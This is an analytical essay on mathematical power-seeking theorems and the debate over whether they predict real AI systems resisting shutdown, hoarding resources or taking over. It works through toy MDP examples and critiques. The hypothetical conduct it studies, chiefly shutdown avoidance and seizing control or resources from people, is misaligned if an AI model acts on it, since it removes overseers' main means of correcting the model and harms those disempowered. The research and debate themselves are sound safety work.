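# How much theorems about simplified environments can tell us about power-seeking by real AI systems

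## What the theorems prove and what they are asked to predict

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised agents. They prove that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep more options open, so shutdown, which leaves only one option, is rarely the best choice. Since the best-known theorem appeared in 2021, people have used it in debates about whether advanced AI systems would resist human control. Some researchers and philosophers treat the theorems as evidence about real systems, while others see them as a useful illustration of an older argument, or a misleading one.

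The older argument concerns instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, which are the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defended a version of it in 2008, and later authors usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom calls some instrumental values "convergent" because securing them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent is still running then, so it has a reason to stay running even if it places no value on its own existence.

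Bostrom wanted to use the thesis to predict how agents would behave. If designers have reliably built a goal into an agent, an observer can predict its behaviour from that goal. If the agent is a copy of a human mind, the observer can start from human motives. If neither is true and nobody knows the agent's goals, the observer might still predict some of its behaviour from the reasons for acting that almost any goal would give it.

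Many people worry that AI developers will end up in that position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, lists resistance to shutdown as a possible result of misalignment, which is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The report also distinguishes the capability to undermine control from the propensity to use that capability, and the theorems are supposed to bear on propensity. An earlier review in the same series, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), recorded that some experts found a loss of control implausible while others found it likely. It also noted that they had no agreed method for estimating the odds, which makes a proof appealing.

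*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to sceptics, among them the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who had suspected that the worry about AI seeking power came from reading human drives into machines. Its proof assumes nothing resembling a human drive, so any tendency to seek power in its results would have to come from the structure of the environment.

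### States, rewards and optimal policies

Their setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where systems learn from reward. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP is finite when its set of states is finite.

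A very small MDP can show how the theorems work. The agent starts with two possible actions. "Shut down" leads to a state called off, and "continue" leads to a hub, from which the agent can choose one of three states, A, B or C. Off, A, B and C are all terminal, so an agent that enters one stays there forever.

The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. At each step the agent receives the number for its current state. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away is worth a quarter of the same reward now. When γ is near 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of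 discounted reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the rewards are 0.5 at the start, 0.1 at the hub, 0.2 at off, 0.9 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.6 at C. Shutting down earns 0.5 and then 0.2 at every later step, a discounted total of 2.3. Continuing to A earns 7.88, so the optimal policy continues. If off and A swap rewards, shutting down earns 8.6, while the best path through the hub, which ends in C, earns 5.45. The optimal policy then shuts down, because off is now the state with the most reward.

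The general rule for this environment is short. Continuing beats shutting down exactly when

(1 − γ) × R(hub) + γ × (the largest of R(A), R(B), R(C)) > R(off),

where R is the reward function. The agent passes through the hub only once, so the hub's own reward drops out of the comparison as γ approaches 1, and what is left is a contest between off and the best of three alternatives. If someone draws every reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability that continuing wins comes to 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that cares about nothing beyond the very next step is as likely to shut down as to continue. For a very far-sighted one, the chance of continuing is close to three in four.

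### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is also how one school of philosophers understands power among people. Their measure, written POWER, takes a state and averages, over many reward functions, how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward that the agent can earn from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't control. The fraction in front rescales the totals so that they don't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

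In the example, an agent in off can only stay there, so V is R(off) / (1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) and multiplying by the fraction leaves R(off), which averages 1/2 when rewards are uniform. An agent at the hub goes to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward, and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. So POWER is 1/2 at off and 3/4 at the hub, whatever the discount rate. An action "seeks power" relative to another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, and in this sense continuing seeks power relative to shutting down.

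These figures depend on the distribution, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the distribution assigns all its probability to a reward function that rewards only off, POWER is 1 at off and 0 at the hub. A sceptic can therefore always name a distribution on which shutdown looks like the powerful choice, and ask why anyone should prefer the uniform one. Much of the paper's mathematics is meant to get around this problem.

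### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The theorems avoid the question of which reward functions are likely by considering what happens when rewards are swapped between states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made from it by swapping which states get which rewards. In the theorems' sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions when it holds for most members of every orbit.

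Four distinct rewards can be assigned to the four terminal states in 24 ways. With γ near 1, the optimal policy goes to the terminal state with the largest reward. That state is off in 6 of the arrangements and A, B or C in the other 18, so continuing is optimal in three quarters of them. (Strictly, the orbit also permutes the rewards of the start and the hub. Six distinct rewards over six states give 720 arrangements, and continuing is optimal in 540 of them, which is again three quarters.) The count is the same for any four distinct rewards.

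Instead of listing cases, the proof takes each arrangement in which off has the largest reward and swaps the rewards of off and A. A then has the largest reward, so the new arrangement favours continuing. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so for every arrangement that favours shutdown there is a separate one that favours continuing. The converse fails, because if B has the largest reward, it still does after the swap.

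The pairing is possible because the options behind "continue" contain a relabelled copy of the options behind "shut down". Renaming off as A turns everything an agent can do in the long run after shutting down into something it can do after continuing, and continuing also offers B and C. In the paper, an option is a "visit distribution", a record of how often (with discounting) the agent will be in each state if it follows a given policy. One set of options contains a copy of another when some relabelling of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged.

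Two kinds of result follow from this condition, and the first holds at every discount rate. If the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, then for most reward functions the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER. A companion result adds a condition on which states the agent can reach by other routes, and shows that the action leading to the larger set tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that these propositions require "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". Even the little example lacks them, because the route to A spends a step at the hub and the route to off does not, so the copy is inexact for any γ below 1.

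The main theorem applies more widely because it doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its long-run behaviour. It sets γ to 1, so that only the agent's long-run average reward counts, and compares the patterns the agent can settle into. The example has four such patterns: staying in off, in A, in B or in C. If one set of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the patterns outside it, then for most reward functions the policies that maximise average reward end up in the larger set.

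In these statements, "most" means only that at least as many members of an orbit strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. When the larger set has a useful pattern left over, there is a strict majority in at least some orbits. The figure in the example is three quarters because there are three states behind the hub. With 99 states there, it would be 99 in 100, which is why the number of states that a modeller chooses to draw matters so much to some critics. The paper leaves open whether an environment with a million such relabellings must produce a stronger tendency than one with a single relabelling.

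The theorems apply to shutdown through a corollary, which says that policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state where the agent could stay for ever, provided that there are other such states. A robot, for example, will tend not to idle for ever at one given spot in a room, though it may well cross that spot. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so if it tends not to end up there, it must also tend not to enter. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but not its scoring. If moving left means being killed by a ghost and staying on the "game over" screen for ever, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, then most reward functions make it better not to go left. Hardly any of these reward functions resemble the game's real score.

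These results do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal. They also cover a distribution with all its weight on one known reward function, in which case they describe what happens when that function's rewards are rearranged. Much of the later dispute is about the fair question of whether rearranged versions of a goal should matter to someone who knows the goal.

### Power as a detour

Optimal agents do not always head for the states with the most POWER. Turner once took an earlier version of the result to mean that they do, and had to withdraw that reading. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he credits the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding the mistake and Shah with the example that explains it. A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that opens a third career and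 still leaves college available afterwards. Trade school has more POWER because it gives access to all three careers. But for most ways of rewarding the careers, the best plan is to go straight to college, because two of the three careers require it and trade school would only delay them.

The published paper includes a case with the same pattern. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. So the theorem supports a narrower claim. When an agent makes an irreversible choice between two branches, and one branch contains a relabelled copy of the other, the larger branch tends to be optimal and to have more POWER. The choice between shutdown and continued operation fits that description fairly well. A long campaign to gather resources before doing anything useful with them may not, since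 the campaign could be like the trade school.

### What the authors left unproved

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The agent in a finite MDP sees the full state of its world, but most real tasks hide part of it. The agent also follows an optimal policy, and the policies that AI systems learn in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues nonetheless expected their key conclusions to generalise, and some later work has removed particular assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops optimality and full observation, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) brings in the training process. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025),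 Tarsney objects that this whole family of results still assumes an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards, and also assumes a good deal about the choices the agent faces.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations that matter more for prediction. First, counting the members of an orbit gives each of them equal weight, but some may be more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. Second, the formal results compare what one agent can do from different states, and they do not yet understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower anyone else. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment.

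### From staying on to taking over

Predictions of catastrophe depend on that conjecture. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, including power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom's definition includes the first two claims and presents the first as implying the second, but Thorstad doubts that it does.

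Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would still not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals will not always sacrifice the rest for something useful to one of them. Nearly everyone pursues money in moderate amounts, while very few people seek control over humanity, in part because it does not appeal to them. An argument that power is useful therefore does not show that AI systems will take it however much that harms people.

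In an MDP, no argument is needed to get from something being useful to an agent to the agent pursuing it, because the agent has one reward function and an optimal policy by definition takes whichever action yields the most reward. The model can also represent scruples, since a modeller can give a very low reward to every state in which the agent has robbed a bank. The orbit then contains that reward function and all its rearrangements, including some that give robbery the highest reward. Counting the reward functions in the orbit doesn't show how often training produces agents with or without scruples, and Thorstad's doubt about real agents is mostly about that frequency.

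He then charges Turner and colleagues with "premise shifting". Arguments for AI catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, have to establish first that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and then that their efforts will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance belongs to the scaling step. It answers the objection that people could switch off a system that tried to take over, but it gives no reason to think that a system would try. For that, Turner and colleagues rely on their conjecture about resources, which they don't argue for at length.

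Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap and finds neither convincing. The first is to argue that an agent must seize as many resources as it can to keep its options open. He replies that disempowering humanity may also close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with, a point he takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He adds that valuing one's options is much weaker than being willing to cause a catastrophe for them. The second is to argue that the theorems show agents seeking POWER, and that this is already dangerous. But POWER is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and those could include benefiting humanity, saving the whales or drinking green tea.

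The objection is right about what Turner and colleagues proved, and they concede it by using the word "conjecture". But Thorstad makes the shutdown result sound narrower than it is. He frames it as a claim about agents that are already pursuing goals whose achievement would disempower humanity, whereas the corollary covers most reward functions, including harmless ones. If A, B and C in the example stand for sorting the post, watering a garden and counting sheep, 18 of the 24 arrangements still favour continuing. If something like that held for real systems, it would matter even if none of them aimed to disempower humanity, because switching a system off is one of the main ways people correct its mistakes.

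That would still be a long way from a takeover, as an extension of the example shows. Suppose the agent has a third action at the start, "seize control", that opens ten new terminal states it can reach in no other way. There are now fourteen terminal states, and with γ near 1, ten fourteenths of the arrangements, about 71 per cent, favour seizing control. If seizing control opens two new states instead of ten, only a third of the arrangements favour it. The theorem applies equally to both versions, but it can't establish which one better represents the world. That requires a separate argument, and a further argument is needed to show that a trained system resembles an agent whose goal could equally well be any member of the orbit.

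The theorems show that, in simplified environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open. What must be true of a real AI system and its environment for this result to be evidence that the system will pursue power, or will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity?

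## The case that the theorems are evidence

People who treat the theorems as evidence argue that the conclusion depends on fewer assumptions about real systems than the 2021 model suggests. It would have little bearing on trained systems if it held only for optimal agents that see their whole world, but researchers have since removed several of the assumptions, usually one or two at a time, and some version of the conclusion has remained each time. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, states the position strongly, treating power-seeking as a result and no longer a hypothesis about future superintelligence because it is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". The measurements it cites come from small simulated grids.

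A proof that drops one assumption often picks up another, though, so the strength of this argument depends on the details of each result.

### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

The oldest result, which predates the 2021 theorem and doesn't count goals, comes from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to formalize Omohundro's claim that capable AI systems would amass resources even if their goals were harmless. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources, produce new ones or leave the total unchanged. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the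 highest sum of these values.

Now suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that nothing that happens there affects the total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that never loses the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces new ones. Their main theorem says that if those new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. Even the best plan that leaves the region alone has a lower total, because taking the resources raises the total from the other regions and the agent is indifferent to what happens in this one.

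Another theorem covers agents that care slightly about what happens in the region. Suppose an agent can get a total utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth less than 4 to the agent, every optimal plan still takes the resources, so a mild concern for the people who live there would not protect them.

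Even an agent that cares a lot about a region might not protect its inhabitants, as a toy example called the Bit Universe suggests. Each region is a row of m cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, permanently turning the cell into an X, or spend a unit of energy to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If one region has no weight, and the others have some weight and start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If the region does have weight, the agent burns its cells or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. The inhabitants might have wanted some other pattern, and an agent with preferences about their region has no more reason to leave it as they like it than an agent with none.

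Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has one big advantage over the 2021 theorem as evidence. Its theorems hold for every goal that meets their conditions, so they avoid the objection that nobody draws an AI system's goal from an orbit. The conditions are that the agent cares little about the region and that taking the region's resources brings it a net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with humans for as long as trade brought in more than force, so their result depends on how much humans could make an agent lose by using force. They think it implausible that a very powerful agent would lose more than it gained by stripping the biosphere, and point out that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. That may be right, but it is an argument about physics and relative strength, and the theorem assumes the net gain rather than proving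 it.

The model also has an agent that always finds the best plan and is separate from the world it acts on, which makes the agent's own destruction awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they have shown Omohundro's intuitions to be correct "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. They re-examined the 2021 proof to find which part needed the agent to be optimal. In the small shutdown environment from the previous section, swapping the rewards of off and A works because the agent's choice moves with the highest reward. The proof may work just as well for an agent that follows the reward clumsily or only some of the time.

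A way of choosing is retargetable if permuting its parameters turns it towards a different outcome. The parameter, written θ, may be a reward function, but it could be any setting that affects what the agent does. Take a small set of outcomes and a large one, and say that θ favours a set when the agent is more likely to end up there than in the other. The way of choosing is n-fold retargetable from the small set to the large one if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

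1. Each permutation turns every θ that favours the small set into one that favours the large set.
2. The permuted θ is still a parameter the agent could have.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same θ, even when they start from different ones that favour the small set.

Every orbit therefore contains at least n times as many parameters that favour the large set as parameters that favour the small one. Each θ that favours the small set has n counterparts that favour the large set, and the last condition ensures that no counterpart is counted twice. So at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit either favours the large set or is neutral. In the small environment, off can swap rewards with A, B or C, so n is 3 and the proportion is at least three quarters, as before. The theorem also proves that more relabellings guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper had left open.

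The assumption of full observability is also unnecessary. The definition involves only the parameter and the probabilities of the outcomes, so it applies regardless of how much of the world the agent can observe.

Satisficers are a good test because an agent that settles for "good enough" looks like an obvious way to avoid the problem. Turner and Tadepalli model one that picks at random among all the outcomes whose value reaches some threshold. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in some order and the threshold is 0.5, so two pass. In 12 of the 24 arrangements, off falls below the threshold and the satisficer is certain to continue. In the other 12, off and one state behind the hub both pass, and the satisficer picks each with probability one half. So half the arrangements favour continuing and none favours shutdown.

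The same appendix has proofs for agents that minimise expected utility, agents that sample a few outcomes and take the best, and Boltzmann-rational agents, whose chance of choosing an outcome rises exponentially with its value. It also covers quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options, at least when they start from a uniform distribution. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. In general, the result applies to any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

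So many rules behave alike because they distinguish between outcomes only by their rewards, if at all. Across all 24 arrangements of the rewards, each of the four end states has each reward equally often, so such a rule must pick each state, including shutdown, a quarter of the time on average, however well or badly the agent chooses. A rule that ignores the rewards and picks an end state at random gives the same figure, and Turner and Tadepalli include it among their examples.

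Choosing an *action* at random is different from choosing an outcome at random. There are only two actions at the start, so an agent that chose between them at random would shut down half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving: someone who turns the steering wheel at random is not driving to a randomly chosen destination. The argument therefore requires competence instead of optimality, meaning that the agent must be able to reach whichever outcome it settles on, but that outcome need not be the best one. This requirement is much weaker, and useful systems will often meet it. I think no other relaxation in this literature strengthens the case as much.

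The theorem doesn't cover every way of making decisions. An agent that always takes the same action whatever its parameters is not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to it.

### Learning to leave the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also consider agents that have to learn, because trained systems don't choose outcomes from a list. Their setting is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is notoriously hard for learning systems because rewards are rare.

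The first example is the player's opening move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose each move has a fixed reward, and a learner has 100 trials in which it mostly repeats the move that looks best and sometimes tries another. It then commits to the best move it has found. If it experiments in a fifth of the trials, it finds the best move with a probability of at least 99.4 per cent. Moving the highest reward to a different move therefore almost always redirects the learner. In each orbit (the set of reward functions made by rearranging the same rewards among the moves), the learner settles on something other than "down" for at least four times as many reward functions as it settles on "down". Although this result has nothing to do with power, since "down" is just one of five moves, it shows that a learning process can be retargetable without being certain to find the optimum.

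The longer game is more relevant. Turner and Tadepalli divide the screens the agent could see after 1,000 steps into those it can reach without leaving the first room and those it can't. Far more screens require leaving, because the rooms, scores and inventories can then vary in many more ways. For an agent that maximises a reward attached to the final screen, the tendency to leave is at least n to 1, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If 50 times as many screens required leaving as didn't, at least 50 in every 51 members of an orbit would favour leaving or be neutral.

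### From states to features

Designers of game-playing systems reward features, such as points scored or items collected, rather than individual screens. Permuting a sensible reward over individual screens would usually produce something that looks like noise, so the reward's orbit, the set of all such permutations, is a poor guide to the goals that people will actually specify.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore also permute the features. The reward is now a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end, so there are only four numbers to rearrange. An agent that stays in the first room finishes with a key or with nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. The weight on keys can swap with any of the other three weights, so n is 3 and at least three quarters of each orbit favours leaving or is neutral. Even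 an agent with only negative weights tends to leave. It gets the most reward by finishing with nothing, and the model has it choose at random among the final screens where it holds nothing, most of which are outside the first room.

That last step depends on a tie-breaking rule, and the small environment shows what can happen without one. Let A, B and C again stand for three harmless tasks, and let the reward depend only on how much of each the agent does. In off it does none of them, so off is worth 0 for any weights. If all three weights are positive, the agent does better by continuing under every permutation. If all three are negative, it always does better by shutting down, because every task is worth less than 0 however the weights are rearranged. The theorem doesn't apply here, since off is no longer a relabelled copy of anything behind the hub.

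The figure returns to three quarters if the "off" state has its own feature. It falls to one half if the modeller describes each end state only by whether the machine is running, because then there are just two weights to swap. The argument carries over from states to features only if swapping two features has the same effect as swapping the corresponding states. Many realistic objectives may meet this condition, but someone has to check each one. Using features makes the goals more believable, but it also makes the result more sensitive to how the modeller describes the end states.

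A real learning algorithm can also show the tendency only if it can get out of the room. DQN, the system DeepMind used to learn Atari games in 2015, explores too poorly to leave, whatever weights the designer puts on the items, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm designed for games like this one, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli infer from this that it is probably retargetable, and they call their analysis semi-formal.

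Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method has to be able to teach many different tasks. If so, weak systems should show little power-seeking and stronger ones more, and the good behaviour of a weak system is no evidence against the theory. Researchers can keep this from becoming an excuse for any failed prediction by testing retargetability directly. They can train the same system on rearranged rewards and see whether its behaviour follows them. The speculation also requires different rewards to give the system different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues that reward, a doubt that Turner later took much further.

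### Goals that fit the training data

Even a feature-level orbit leaves out the effect of training on which goal the system ends up with. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind, starts from this objection. Training is supposed to rule out most bad goals, so the question is whether shutdown avoidance is still common among the goals that are left.

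"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that an agent learns a goal in training. It represents this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used. The paper defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its training behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

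Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Every state it can reach from there, including shutdown, is new to it. Training did not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards with one another keeps the goal in the compatible set. This restores the symmetry that the orbit argument needs, but only among unfamiliar states.

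The rest of the proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which the agent can return to repeatedly. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it collects a recurrent state's reward on every visit, with later visits discounted. If the discounted number of visits is more than one and shutdown is still optimal, the shutdown state must have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the higher one repeatedly by carrying on, so shutdown stops being optimal. Each recurrent state with a discounted number of visits above one gives a separate swap. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, subject to the usual allowance for ties.

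The number of states that pass depends on the discount rate, γ. Suppose an agent can first reach a state at step 5 and then return every ten steps. The discounted number of visits is about 0.46 when γ is 0.8, which is too low for the state to pass, and about 10 when γ is 0.99, which is high enough.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Their result depends heavily on one of these, that rewards are never negative. In the 2021 model, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting the reward for the off state forever, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, shutdown ends the rewards, so adding a constant can change the best action. If the four end states of the small environment have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with γ at 0.9 and no reward at the hub, carrying on is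 best in all 24 arrangements. If the four rewards are made negative, shutting down is best in all 24, because it stops the losses. Developers often give agents a small penalty for each step to make them finish quickly, and an agent that had learned to value every step negatively would favor being shut down.

The condition that shutdown is new to the agent matters just as much. If developers had regularly shut the agent down in training, its behaviour there would constrain the reward of the shutdown state, so the proof could not swap that reward freely. The proof also requires that the agent could not reach the new states during training. Otherwise, a high reward in one of them might have led a far-sighted agent to behave differently in training, and the rearranged goal would no longer fit what it actually did. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to a system that moves into a wholly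 unfamiliar setting, while most deployed systems meet a mix of familiar and new situations.

Although *The Veto Variable* is confident in its overall conclusion, it describes this result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training, without removing it. The result also still assumes optimality, since the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. But given this result, developers can't answer the earlier theorems by dismissing shutdown avoidance merely because their system behaved well in training, because many goals that would produce the same good behaviour in training would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

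### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly changed the setting. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment, and Self-AIXI, a variant that also predicts its own actions. They show that one term in Self-AIXI's mathematics can be read as a measure of empowerment, roughly the influence an agent has over what happens to it next. They also prove that under suitable conditions Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. From this they argue that such agents seek states with many options out of curiosity as well as for reward. This argument adds something new to the case because it doesn't rely on counting goals. It is also less direct, because the link to power-seeking depends on interpreting a term already in the agent's design, and real systems are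 very different from AIXI.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more general and defines three versions of instrumental convergence, of different strengths, in an abstract decision framework. Tarsney finds an "important kernel of truth" in the idea. He also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, which limits how much anyone can predict from instrumental convergence. Thorstad's 2026 survey covers a range of power-seeking theorems but takes the 2021 model as its main case.

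### Which assumptions remain

The table compares the main theorems on the assumptions that critics most often question. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem has two rows because the general result and its application to item weights rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Optimal choice | Full observability | Finite states | Symmetry over goals | Fixed options | Training modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
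| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Yes | Yes, the agent knows how its world works | Yes | No, but the agent must care little about the region | Yes | No |
| Turner and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over states | Yes | No |
| Turner and Tadepalli, general theorem | No | No | Not in the theorem, but in its applications | Yes, over any parameter | Yes | Optional, as in the five-move learner |
| Turner and Tadepalli, item weights | Yes in the proof, no in the informal argument | No | Yes | Yes, over features | Yes | Informally |
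| Krakovna and Kramar | Yes, for the learned goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, over states unseen in training | Yes | Only as a limit on which goals are possible |

In every model, the modeller lists the possible states, outcomes or actions in advance, and nothing the agent does can add to the list. This is the only feature in the table that all the models share. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe, resources unlock actions, but only ones listed from the start. Almost all the models also assume finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli don't require this for their general theorem, but they say they can't yet see how to apply it to a partly hidden world with infinitely many states.

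Every result also relies on unrealistic assumptions that no model in this family has yet dropped. The agent has a fixed goal, or at least a fixed parameter, while it acts. It is competent enough to bring about the outcomes it selects. The modeller always builds the environment so that carrying on, or taking resources, opens up more options than the alternative does. None of the models includes people who change their own plans in response to what the agent does.

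The treatment of goals is harder to classify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent cares little about the region it takes resources from, while the other results give every rearrangement of a goal equal weight. None of them uses the facts of a training process to work out how often the resulting goals would favour restraint. Krakovna and Kramar come closest, but they still have to assume a uniform draw.

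The relaxations also come from different theorems. Turner and Tadepalli don't assume optimality, but they don't limit the orbit to goals that fit a system's training data. Krakovna and Kramar impose that limit but assume optimality. No theorem in the table drops all three assumptions of optimality, full observability and equal weighting of goals.

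## The case that the theorems say little about trained systems

Most critics of the theorems accept the proofs but doubt that an agent acting optimally for some rearranged goal has much in common with a trained neural network. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this doubt in a long online exchange with Alex Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorem. Turner disagreed at the time but later decided that Ngo had been right.

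### Spherical cows

Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably come to seek things like survival and resources if it were trained on a random reward function. But real training starts with a neural network that has random weights. Trained on a random reward function, such a network would probably settle early into mediocre behaviour and never form anything worth calling a goal. Developers also choose the rewards at every stage, so Ngo thought they could plausibly end up with intelligent systems that lacked what large-scale ambition requires.

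He then called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He pointed out that the optimal policy for a human would be the best arrangement of neurons for reproducing, and that a person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing a vast amount. Studying such a person would not show how actual people behave.

Turner compared himself to the physicist in the joke who models a cow as a sphere, and Ngo to someone objecting that real cows aren't spheres. He thought that starting with the sphere and then asking which differences from a real cow matter would get further than refusing to think about spherical cows. He described power-seeking by optimal agents as a relaxed problem, an easier version of the real one that theorists can solve first and use to correct their intuitions. Proofs about nearly optimal agents would be strictly harder. He added that if a safety proposal fails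 for an optimal agent, its defenders need a strong account of why realistic training will turn out differently.

Ngo replied that many simplified models, such as behaviourism, leave the people who study them understanding less than before. He included optimal policies because he thought they were a different phenomenon from skill. In a small environment, an optimal policy is in effect a table listing the best action for every state, which Ngo called a cheat sheet. Someone with a complete cheat sheet for chess would never make a mistake, but would need none of a grandmaster's abilities. In an environment resembling the real world, working out the table would take infinite computing power. Ngo said that Turner could make his cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so that it would swallow the hill like a black hole instead of rolling down it. He also compared the theorems to the philosopher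 Ned Block's use of "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic list, to draw conclusions about intelligence.

He also denied that anyone has to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game *StarCraft*, yet he could say with confidence that AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* system, was not going to take over the world.

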